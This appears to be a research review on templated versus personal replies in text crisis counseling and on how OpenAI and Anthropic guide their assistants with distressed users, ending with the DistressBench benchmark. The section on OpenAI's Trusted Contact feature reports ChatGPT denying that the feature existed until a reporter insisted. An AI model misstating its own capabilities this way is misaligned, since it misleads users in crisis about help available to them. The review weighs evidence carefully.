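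The timing in the Canadian chats is a poor model for an assistant because Cox and colleagues excluded chats under 30 minutes, and a user may leave an assistant after two or three replies. The assistant may therefore have to listen and help in the same message, as crisis counselors sometimes do when they acknowledge a feeling in one sentence and ask about next steps in another.

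## Prewritten messages and counselor training at the Dutch 113 helpline

A counselor who wants to acknowledge a feeling and suggest a next step in the same message can save time by inserting a macro, a message that somebody wrote in advance for use in many chats. Macros are scripted responses in the strictest sense, because even the wording is fixed. The closest evidence on how they work comes from 113 Suicide Prevention, the national suicide prevention helpline in the Netherlands. It received almost 185,000 calls and chats in 2023, according to CWI's *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services*. (CWI is the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science.)

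*The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes* (Salmi, 2024) describes macros (prewritten messages) at 113 that offer a standard set of coping options or sometimes a list of websites. It gives no rule for when counselors should insert a macro and no count of how often they do. Salmi advises building rapport with personal replies first and being open about using a macro.

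### How a model linked outcomes to messages

Between August 2021 and January 2023, people who used the chat service rated nine statements before and after their chat, including "I feel hopeless", "I feel trapped" and "I have the desire to live". Salmi added up each person's ratings and classed the chat as improved if the total showed less distress afterward, and as not improved otherwise. This classification doesn't distinguish a one-point fall in distress from a twenty-point fall, or somebody who stayed the same from somebody who got worse.

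The study covers 6,903 chats, but more people than that filled in both questionnaires. Chats after which people's scores improved were much more common, so Salmi randomly discarded some of them until the two groups were equal in size. This left 6,000 chats for building the model, and he used another 903 to test it. He doesn't report how many chats he discarded or how many people skipped the second questionnaire. He also left out people who already had the best possible score, and cut the opening safety check from every transcript.

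The analysis then went through these steps:

1. A Dutch language model turned each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A second program gave every counselor message a weight and calculated the weighted average of all of them. It did the same separately for the other person's messages.
3. From these averages, the program calculated a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 predicts improvement.
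4. Salmi kept only the test chats that the program had classified correctly and confidently, with a score below 0.2 or above 0.8.
5. In those chats, he picked out the counselor messages with unusually high weights. He also removed counselor messages one at a time to see which removals affected the prediction most.
6. Two clinical psychologists from the helpline read the selected messages and labeled what the counselor was doing in each.

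The weights in the second step come from a score that the program learns to assign to each message:

weight of a message = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the counselor's messages)

If a counselor sends three messages with scores of 0, 0 and 1, their weights are 21%, 21% and 58%, so the third message contributes more to the prediction than the other two together.

In the improved chats, the selected messages mostly praised or encouraged the person ("You're amazing for taking this on right away") or showed involvement by thinking through the problem with them and suggesting steps that suited their situation. Less often, the messages asked open questions or asked what the person wanted to do.

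The most common pattern in the chats without improvement was an early ending, for instance because the person was in an unsafe situation. In these chats, the counselor typically referred the person to a doctor, another helpline or emergency services. In the second pattern, the helpline was busy and the counselor apologized for slow replies. The third pattern was a poor connection with the person, which showed in the counselor's use of prewritten messages and lists, and in replies that missed what the person had said.

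### Why an influential message is not a proven cause

The program classified 68.3% of the 903 test chats correctly. The published figures imply that about half of the chats showed improvement, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The transcripts therefore contain some information about outcomes, but the program still misclassified about 286 chats.

A high weight means that a message affected the prediction, not necessarily the person. One of the most influential messages in the improved chats praised someone for planning to discuss a problem with a therapist. The person had already made that plan, so the praise may have been a result of progress. Salmi noticed the same problem with messages in which counselors thanked people for a compliment.

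A similar objection applies to early endings. If a counselor ends a chat because someone is in danger and needs emergency services, that person will probably still be in distress when the second questionnaire appears, even though continuing the chat might have been worse for them.

Macros may also be more common in chats that are already going badly. If someone has turned down every suggestion, a counselor who has run out of ideas might insert the standard list, and the person might leave as hopeless as before. The macro would then be a sign of a difficult chat, and a personal reply might have done no better. A heavy workload could also link macros to worse outcomes, since a counselor with several chats open may both reply late and use more macros.

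Research on another tool at 113 makes this more plausible. Salmi and others built a program that shows counselors excerpts from similar past chats. In a randomized trial, 27 counselors had the tool and 21 did not. Salmi's *From Words to Actions* reports that the tool didn't significantly raise counselors' confidence in their own ability, but that they often used it in longer, more complex conversations. According to CWI, counselors mostly turned to it when they didn't know how to get through to the person. If counselors use macros in the same circumstances, macros will be associated with poor outcomes even if they do no harm.

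Counselors under pressure also seem willing to use someone else's words. In *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2021) gave 24 interns, volunteers and trainees two minutes to reply at a difficult point in a simulated chat. When given written advice from a senior colleague, most copied it with little or no change. They rated the advice 1.46 on a scale from −3 (hindering) to 3 (useful), compared with −0.21 for excerpts from past chats.

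The fourth step of the 2024 analysis also introduces a bias. If a counselor used a macro and the person improved, but the program had predicted no improvement, the chat counted as an error and the psychologists never saw it. They were therefore less likely to see macros that had worked. Salmi writes in the abstract that macros "had negative effects on help seekers", but this method cannot establish that.

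The finding still justifies testing macros. In one of the chats without improvement, an influential message listed relaxation exercises among four ways to cope. In one of the improved chats, the counselor asked whether the person knew any relaxation exercises, since these usually help with panic attacks too. The advice is similar, but the second message is a question and seems to respond to something the person had said. In a test, whenever a counselor selected a macro, the software could randomly either insert it as written or ask the counselor to put the same advice in their own words. This would separate the effect of the wording from the effects of the advice and the chat's difficulty.

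### Templates and genuine concern at Crisis Text Line

Counselors at Crisis Text Line can also choose from a bank of common phrases. *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations* (Buda, Tripodi and colleagues, 2024) studied how using these templates relates to whether texters believed the counselor was genuinely concerned for their well-being. Of 404,017 rated conversations from 2017 to 2023, the study used 50,000 to build its models and 10,000 to test them.

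They counted a message as templated if it closely matched one of the 500 most common counselor messages. To measure the match, they divided both messages into overlapping three-part sequences:

similarity = 2 × shared sequences / (sequences in the first message + sequences in the second)

Two messages with 40 sequences each reach the similarity threshold of 0.9 if they share 36 of them. This measure counts a common greeting typed by hand as a template and misses templates that the counselor has rewritten.

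The table gives the odds ratio for a favorable rating when each feature rises by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the conversation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Average positivity of the counselor's language | 1.53 |
| Share of counselor turns with an affirmation | 1.10 |
| Share of templated messages | 0.94 |
| Counselor's use of "I" and "me" | 0.94 |
| Share of counselor turns with self-disclosure | 0.93 |
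| Gap in reading level between counselor and texter | 0.90 |
| Gap in emotional tone between counselor and texter | 0.66 |

Templated messages are associated with slightly lower ratings. Overall, 86% of ratings were favorable. From that baseline, a one-step rise in templated messages is associated with a drop to about 85%, and a one-step rise in the gap in emotional tone between counselor and texter with a drop to about 80%. Whether texters feel that the counselor cares seems to depend much more on whether the tone fits than on whether the counselor typed every word. Positive language was associated with better ratings, but a reply much more cheerful than the texter's message could still seem insincere.

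These results have some of the same weaknesses as the Dutch ones. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for favorable and unfavorable ratings) of 66.2%, against 50.8% for random guesses. Buda and colleagues point out that counselors may write more positively because the texter already feels better. Their finding on affirmations also relied on software that was often wrong. In their test, only 46% of the messages it labeled as affirmations were affirmations.

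Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations*, which analyzed more than 57,000 conversations, advises counselors to match the length, speed and tone of the texter's messages, avoid talking about themselves, and not overuse templates. Texters who felt that the counselor was genuinely concerned were ten times as likely to find the conversation helpful and five times as likely to say they were less suicidal by the end. As in the Lifeline interviews, though, the texters gave all these ratings themselves, so gratitude could explain part of the link. But in the full study, counselors who wrote more formally than the texter tended to get better ratings, so an assistant that matches tone probably shouldn't imitate a teenager's slang.

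### What makes a reply feel generic

Unlike ratings, interviews can show what texters dislike about templates. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 people aged 18 to 25 in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service. One called the conversations "repetitive and scripted", and another compared them to automated customer service. They were describing human counselors, but users of AI assistants also complain of generic replies.

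One participant had received the same breathing exercise each time he contacted a service. He asked to skip the breathing exercises because they didn't usually work for him, but the counselor sent them anyway. The counselor had ignored what he said, and better wording would not have solved that. Another participant wanted a response to the specific things she had shared. Participants also complained that counselors offered resources too early, or offered resources that participants had already said wouldn't help.

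People who return to a service are more likely to recognize a script. Of the 25 participants who said how often they had used a text service, 15 had done so at least four times. A stock sentence that works well the first time may work badly when the same person receives it again.

Many participants still valued the services for their privacy and for the time to think before replying. Their views of the benefits were mixed. One recalled that texting had made them feel slightly worse as a teenager but had given them some clarity as an adult. LaForge and colleagues recruited a convenience sample, and 85% of participants belonged to a sexual minority, so the interviews can identify problems but can't establish how common they are.

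*Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* (Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues, 2024) suggests that vague sympathy can also sound generic. The researchers analyzed 314 of the 1,153 text and chat conversations that the US National Child Abuse Hotline held in July 2020. They compared the 45 that users rated best on every question with those that users rated worst. The worst-rated conversations were about as long but tended to contain more statements meant to build rapport.

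Counselors in the less successful conversations often wrote things like "I'm sorry to hear that" or repeated the person's own phrases. In the successful ones, they more often named the reason for their sympathy, as in "I am sorry to hear Mama is sick". Several users asked whether they were talking to a bot. Schwab-Reese and colleagues suggest that counselors who respond specifically may build rapport sooner and so need fewer empathic statements. It's also possible that counselors keep offering sympathy because the person isn't responding to it. There were too few conversations for a statistical test, but the pattern is a reason not to score an assistant by how many empathic sentences it writes.

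### When software drafts the reply

Prewritten messages are generic because nobody wrote them for a specific conversation. An AI system can adapt by drafting a new reply to each message, but its replies can still feel generic. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines such a system at a WhatsApp-based crisis service in India. Counselors could request a draft at any point and then send, edit or discard it.

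Over seven months, 108 counselors sent 94,209 messages with the system's help, 70.5% of them without substantial edits. In the 27,778 messages they changed substantially, the most common edit was to remove a question (55.0%). They removed an empathic statement in 33.5% and added one in 7.5%. During observed sessions, some counselors cut or softened early questions so that the person seeking help could lead the conversation.

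Of the 56 counselors who answered a survey, 98.2% called the system helpful, but 23.2% mentioned repetitive drafts and 21.4% said it sounded robotic. Some complained that it moved on to coping techniques or solutions too soon. People who contact a helpline can't reliably tell who wrote a message. At the same service, they suspected AI in 1.5% of conversations that had involved none, and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

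Pham and colleagues didn't measure how the people seeking help fared, so the edits show only what counselors preferred. But a third of the edited drafts had more expressions of empathy than the counselor wanted. Adding a sympathetic sentence to every reply is therefore unlikely to make an assistant sound more personal.

### Training counselors in motivational interviewing

Services can also try to improve replies by training their counselors. Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, tested a short course in motivational interviewing at 113. This counseling style aims to help people change by resolving their mixed feelings. For example, someone may think treatment could help but fear that asking for it will lead to a hospital stay. If the counselor argues for treatment, the person may only argue against it. The counselor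 might instead ask what would be better if treatment worked, so that the person voices the reasons for seeking it.

Counselors first listen nondirectively, in the style of Carl Rogers, and agree with the person on a topic. They then try to draw out change talk (statements in favor of change) and limit sustain talk (statements against it). If the person seems ready, they plan concrete steps together. Research on motivational interviewing in other settings suggests that it works mainly by eliciting change talk.

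The counselors normally followed a five-phase model in which they build rapport, clarify the person's story, set a goal, work it out and close the chat. The researchers first collected questionnaires from people whose counselors used this model. They then paused, trained the same counselors in two workshops totaling about seven hours, and collected questionnaires again. Counselors could also attend weekly coaching, though the researchers had the impression that most went to at most one or two sessions.

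Comparing each counselor's chats under the two methods removes lasting differences between counselors, such as a naturally warm manner. But the study didn't randomly assign people to the methods, and the chats for each method took place in different seasons. The analysis covers 756 of the 14,419 people who contacted the helpline during the study, or about 5%. Many of the others presumably spoke to counselors who weren't taking part, so this isn't the response rate. People who were pleased with their chat may still have been more willing to fill in the second questionnaire.

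Ratings improved after the chat on all nine statements, with either method. For the statement about the urge to kill oneself, the average fell by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Training counselors in motivational interviewing made no significant difference to any of the nine. On suicidal urges, the estimated difference was 0.03 points in favor of the usual method, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 in favor of motivational interviewing to 0.30 in favor of the usual method, so a large added benefit from this course is unlikely. The results don't show how much either method helped, because there was no group without a chat.

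The researchers coded only chats from after the training, so they couldn't measure whether it changed what counselors did. In those chats, 93% of counselors' responses were consistent with the method and 61% of their questions were open, both above the benchmarks for beginners. However, only about 40% of the relevant statements from the people they chatted with were change talk (the paper's text gives 48%), compared with a benchmark of 78%. That benchmark comes from research on drinking and may be too high for people in a suicidal crisis, who often need to talk about their pain first.

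*Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* (Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at 253 of these chats. It classed only 18.5% of counselors' messages as the kind that draws out change talk, such as an affirmation or a question about the benefits of a change. Counselors had largely learned the techniques but did not often use them for their main purpose. Janssen and colleagues think this may explain the lack of a difference, but they acknowledge that a single chat may not be able to achieve more with someone in such distress.

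The ASIST trial in the United States had a better result, and its trained counselors explored callers' reasons for living more than untrained counselors did, which is close to the aim of motivational interviewing. The two results could both be explained if people benefit from putting such reasons into words and gain little from open questions that don't lead them to do so. But the US course lasted two days, and silent monitors rated the US callers, while people in the Dutch study rated themselves.

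## How OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models, and what the law requires

The Dutch helpline taught its counselors motivational interviewing, but they often didn't use it for its main purpose. AI developers also can't be sure that a model will follow their instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the version dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the Spec. The text is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave, but weaker evidence of how it actually responded to users.

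### From refusing to staying in the conversation

In 2022, OpenAI's rules had the model refuse content about self-harm. The 2024 Model Spec told it to stay in the conversation and offer support. The October 2025 version kept that approach and told the assistant that it "should never change or quit the conversation".

An assistant can refuse a request and keep talking to the person who made it. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, the assistant declines to give a suicidal user harmful information, mentions the 988 Lifeline and offers to listen. Under OpenAI's rules, a helpline number alone is not an adequate reply. For another user, who says they might kill themselves, OpenAI lists three replies that break the rules. One says the assistant is not a therapist, then gives a helpline number. Another tells the user that life has many great things to offer, and the third changes the subject.

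### What the October 2025 rules fixed

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority. Nothing anyone writes to the model can override a root-level instruction. A user-level instruction is a default that users, and companies that build apps on OpenAI's model, can override by explicitly asking for something else. The ban on encouraging self-harm is at root level, and most of the advice on supporting people is at user level.

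| Instruction | Authority | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Don't encourage or enable self-harm | Root | Which requests would enable it |
| Convey that the user isn't alone and that help exists | Root | How to put it |
| Always advise immediate help if danger is imminent | Root | Whether danger is imminent |
| Respond to indirect signs as to direct ones | Root | Whether the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" |
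| Begin by acknowledging the user's feelings | User | Which feelings, and how to put it |
| Provide crisis resources | User | Whether this is appropriate |
| Never change or quit the conversation | User | How to continue it |

These rules specify several steps and a little about their order, but none of the wording. They also leave a lot to the model's judgment, particularly when a user only hints at suicide.

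The distinction between root and user level matters most in other companies' apps. A company with a homework app could override the default of staying in the conversation by explicitly telling the assistant to discuss only schoolwork, but it could not remove the assistant's duty to advise seeking immediate help when a student is in imminent danger.

OpenAI offers its sample replies as illustrations, but a model could easily pick up their phrases. Both samples that refuse a risky request tell the user that they are not alone and that people care deeply about them. Such general sympathy was common in the worst-rated conversations at the US child abuse hotline. The reply to the user who may be suicidal is more specific, because it mentions their feeling that they have let people down.

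Neither section on distress tells the assistant to ask directly about suicide, which the 988 Lifeline requires of its counselors in every conversation. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday object that could be used for self-harm. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests a crisis helpline "if you're feeling like you might harm yourself", but it doesn't ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. Someone who needs the object to move out of their flat gets no answer and isn't invited to explain, while someone in danger can ignore the suggestion without saying whether they are at risk.

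OpenAI had good reason to include this example. *What ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) describes a published test in which GPT-4o, an older model, gave a literal and potentially dangerous answer to someone who had just lost a job. The approved reply is much safer. But the assistant could tell the two users apart by asking a direct question, and crisis-line research gives little reason to fear that asking would do harm.

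A separate OpenAI rule may discourage the assistant from asking about suicide. OpenAI tells it never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse a request. One example is a question about the volume of a spherical bomb, where the aim is to avoid treating curious people as suspects. Asking about suicide has a different purpose, which is to find out what help the person needs. A model could still confuse the two purposes, because in the job-loss example the same question would serve both.

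OpenAI also tells the assistant to help users feel heard and explore their experience, rather than focus on "fixing" the problem. This fits the Quebec study better than the 2007 US study, whose results favored collaborative problem-solving, or the Canadian chats, where moving to problem-solving sooner was associated with better outcomes. The evidence better supports a warning against starting with solutions than one that covers the whole conversation. But the instruction is a user-level default, so users can override it by asking for practical help, such as what to say to their father tomorrow.

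### Delusions, mania and reliance on the assistant

The October 2025 revision also covered delusions and mania. Under it, the assistant should affirm how the user feels without affirming an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. OpenAI illustrates this with two users who believe television newscasters can read their thoughts.

The first user shows no distress. The assistant suggests that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. The second user is becoming stressed and wants to know why the newscasters are targeting them. OpenAI marks nearly the same reply to this user as flawed because it doesn't address the distress. In the approved reply, the assistant acknowledges the stress, says that such experiences can be a symptom of it, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts.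 The two users' beliefs are almost the same, so a response based only on the belief would be wrong for one of them.

OpenAI published a longer sample reply alongside the revision. In it, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help. The assistant replies that no aircraft can do this, then gives five grounding steps, an explanation of the feeling of being targeted, a list of people to talk to and the 988 number. It ends by asking what frightens the user most. Each part is defensible, but together they are a lot for a frightened person to take in. It might have been better to start with the question, since the user's answer could show which of the other parts would help.

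OpenAI's root-level rule on reliance forbids the assistant from engaging in a relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". If a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the assistant should sympathize but ask whether they have told their friends how they feel.

This rule limits the harm that staying in the conversation could do. An assistant that never leaves or loses patience may become easier to talk to than any person. In another of OpenAI's sample replies, the assistant tells a user who prefers talking to AI that it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them. It also promises to be available "anytime you want to think out loud". The promise is accurate, but it could encourage the kind of dependence that Chayn tries to avoid.

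### Rules for teenagers

*OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025)*, published that December, set out principles for users aged 13 to 17. There are four commitments:

- put teen safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals"
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults
- set clear expectations

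The first commitment ranks the principles, which SAMHSA doesn't do. If a teenager's wish for privacy conflicts with their safety, safety comes first. OpenAI tells the model to take extra care with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. If the risk is imminent, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis service. The model still has to judge whether the risk is imminent and how to avoid sounding condescending.

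These rules can also affect adults. OpenAI was beginning to introduce software that predicts a user's age, and planned to apply the teenage settings whenever the software was unsure. An adult in distress could receive replies designed for a 15-year-old until they verified their age. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update in August 2026, which clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

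OpenAI has also added safeguards outside the conversation. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive safety alerts. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had not worked as intended. Even a perfect reply to the teenager would not make up for a missed alert that a parent was relying on.

### The October 2026 version, and Anthropic's different approach

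OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version is built on five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to people's circumstances and following professional norms. OpenAI also cut much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using context, including memories of earlier conversations.

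This gives the model more room to adapt, but the change may be modest in practice. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He criticized many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness in guidance on distress, because many people would be unsure how to answer the user who has lost a job, while few need an example to know that an assistant shouldn't encourage suicide.

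Under the new text, the model should also consider what users might want on reflection, without treating its prediction as their decision. This works well for someone about to send an angry email but is harder to apply to a suicidal person, who may want very different things tonight and next week. In that case, the model will need firm safety rules as well as respect for the person's choices.

Anthropic calls its main guidance for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the difference may have grown. An approach based on character relies on the model to work out what a caring and sensible person would do when talking to a distressed user, which should help with messages that nobody foresaw. Rules of action are easier to test, because reviewers can check whether the assistant advised immediate help more easily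 than they can agree on whether it showed good character.

The two approaches differ in degree, since OpenAI's rules on distress depend heavily on words such as "credible" and "appropriate", which call for the same kind of judgment. Neither style of document shows how the models behave. Transluce tested models from both companies and found that newer ones were significantly better with users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide.

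### The 2025 compliance figures

OpenAI published its own test results with the October 2025 revision. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 with an update released on October 3. An automated grader scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Clinicians separately compared the updated model with GPT-4o.

| Area | Compliant, August | Compliant, October | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) |
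|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The share of noncompliant responses on suicide and self-harm fell from 23% to 9%. With 1,000 conversations, chance would usually move either score by no more than two or three percentage points, so the model almost certainly improved on this test.

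It is less clear what the test measures, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to score it. OpenAI wrote these guides to desired and undesired behavior, which it calls "taxonomies", and had outside experts review them. A model taught from a guide should do better when graded against that guide. If the guide omits something important, such as asking directly about suicide, the model can score highly without doing it.

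The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on the automated scores. More than 170 clinicians supported OpenAI's research, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses. These reviewers also preferred the new model, but by less than the automated scores might suggest, especially for psychosis and mania. The two results are only loosely comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

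The 52% reduction is also relative, and OpenAI didn't report the actual rates. If GPT-4o had given undesired responses in 40% of the clinicians' cases, the new model would have done so in about 19%, but if GPT-4o's rate had been 10%, the new model's would have been about 5%.

These figures come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad responses, so that the test would leave room for improvement. They therefore don't show how often responses failed ordinary users. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI estimated that noncompliant responses had fallen by 65%, but again did not give the original rate.

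### Reading risk across a conversation

A message that seems harmless can mean something else given what the user wrote an hour earlier, but the assistant may not have that earlier message. According to the October 2025 Model Spec, some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process in full, so the software keeps the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts are missing.

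*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes two changes. OpenAI trained the model to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it interprets a later request. To cover signs spread over several conversations, it introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

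Suppose a user writes on Monday that their family would be better off without them. On Wednesday, in a new chat, they ask how to give away their dog. An assistant that can't see Monday's message would probably suggest a rehoming charity. If it has a note of that message, it can ask how the user has been since and why they want to give the dog away.

OpenAI reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. These are the most recent figures of this kind, but they can't be compared with the 91%. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most 67%, since a higher one would have risen above 100%. But OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations in October 2025, so the two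 results must come from different tests, and the newer test was probably harder.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Mistakes in them can affect later conversations. If a summary wrongly records that a novelist's dark scene was about the novelist, the assistant may treat later questions with suspicion. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries, but wrong summaries would affect too few people to change that result. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the announcement whether users can see or correct the summaries, which the trauma-informed principle of transparency suggests they should be able to do.

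### Trusted Contact

Assessing a user's risk correctly helps only if someone can act on it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist hadn't known how badly off she was. ChatGPT had recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to reach a human trained to assess risk and get them into care.

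In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name somebody in ChatGPT's settings whom ChatGPT can alert if it detects a serious safety risk. This gives a general-purpose assistant a limited version of crisis lines' long-standing ability to send help. The user agrees to the alerts in advance, whereas the Lifeline's counselors have sent the police or an ambulance to some callers without their consent.

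But users have to find the feature first. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that the reporter, the editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT directly, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after she insisted.

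This was an informal check by a few people, and the colleague was using ChatGPT's voice mode, which OpenAI said did not yet support the feature. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress, and that adoption was good, though it gave no numbers. Even so, an assistant that denies having a safety feature is not being as transparent as OpenAI asks it to be.

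It may also be too late to suggest the feature during a crisis. Wilcox would rather OpenAI offered it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. In focus groups she and her colleagues ran, people wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who heads a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden, so those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact.

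### The Raine family's lawsuit

The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, is suing OpenAI. They allege that the company weakened ChatGPT's protections when it replaced its rule to refuse with a rule to keep the conversation going. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations.

Neither the allegation nor the denial is a finding of fact. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. It asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but an opening complaint does give only one side.

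The published rules can't settle the dispute either, because they show what OpenAI told its models to do at a given date, not how ChatGPT replied to one teenager or whether a different reply would have saved his life. They do show that the instructions to refuse harmful requests and to stay in the conversation don't contradict each other. A model could still follow one and not the other, for instance by staying supportive for so long that it begins to grant requests it should have refused.

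### What a required crisis protocol compels

California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions are the main attempts to turn such practices into legal duties. According to Moen, both now require a crisis protocol. This duty compels a step, in the sense used for crisis lines, because the company must decide in advance what happens when a user shows signs of suicide risk instead of leaving every case to the model's judgment. The duty alone doesn't dictate the assistant's wording or stop it from responding to the rest of the message.

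Companies can also carry out part of a protocol outside the model's reply. In December 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT was displaying local helplines through a partnership with ThroughLine. If the interface supplies the numbers, the assistant can respond to the person in its own words. Fixed wording also does less damage in a list of phone numbers, which few people expect to sound personal.

A separate banner still has to appear at the right moment. Moen cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. In another test, none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. A company can have a protocol that misses most of the people it was written for, so regulators would need to check how often the protocol triggers as well as whether it exists.

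## DistressBench: scoring assistants against clinicians' criteria

A crisis protocol can trigger every time and still produce a poor reply. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark that examines the reply itself. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on 718 conversations in which a user is in distress, often because of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

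Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors, rather than real users, wrote the user messages and tried to capture how distressed people type. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The subjects range from suicide planning to grief, loneliness and fear of death.

### How a reply earns its score

Every conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, and there are 6,901 criteria in all. Each describes one thing the reply should do or avoid. Its weight, from 1 to 20, reflects how important the clinician thought it was in that conversation. Three LLM judges decide separately whether the reply meets the criterion, and the majority verdict counts. The score is:

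score = total weight of the criteria the reply meets / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a recently divorced father writes late at night that everyone would be better off without him and that his children are away this week. An invented rubric for his message, shorter than the real ones, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of a crisis line | 20 | Yes |
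| Suggests something that could ease his distress tonight | 15 | No |
| Recognizes that he may be suicidal | 10 | Yes |
| Responds with empathy to his week without the children | 10 | Yes |
| Says that the assistant is not a clinician | 5 | No |

The reply earns 40 of 60 points, or 67%. A reply that left out the crisis line but met the other four criteria would also earn 40 points. A developer would have to check the result on each criterion to see whether the father got the crisis line's number.

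A model's overall score is its average across the 718 conversations, with three attempts at each.

A Google model drafted each rubric from the clinician's notes, with one criterion for each of seven dimensions of support, and the clinician then revised it. In the 659 conversations for which the draft survives, clinicians kept only 531 of the 4,613 drafted criteria word for word and added 1,731 new ones. The wording is therefore largely theirs, but they started from the same seven topics for every conversation.

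### What the models left out

Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, scored highest, at 88.4%. The median score was 71.4%, and the lowest was Llama 4 Maverick's 41.2%. Many of the differences between models are too small to mean much. For example, seven models with scores between 71.2% and 73.6%, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude, are statistically indistinguishable.

The clinicians also prepared a reference reply for each conversation, and these scored 98.7%, so one reply can meet nearly all the criteria. The score doesn't show how clinicians would do in a live chat, because they revised these replies with the rubric in front of them, while the models never saw it.

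The median model met every criterion in 2.3% of conversations. This figure makes its performance sound worse than it is, because a model with a 71% chance of meeting each of ten unrelated criteria would meet all ten only about 3% of the time.

The scores for each dimension are more informative:

| Dimension | What earns credit | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | Saying that the assistant is not a clinician or a replacement for professional care | 8.3% | 84.6% |
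| De-escalation | Steps that could reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
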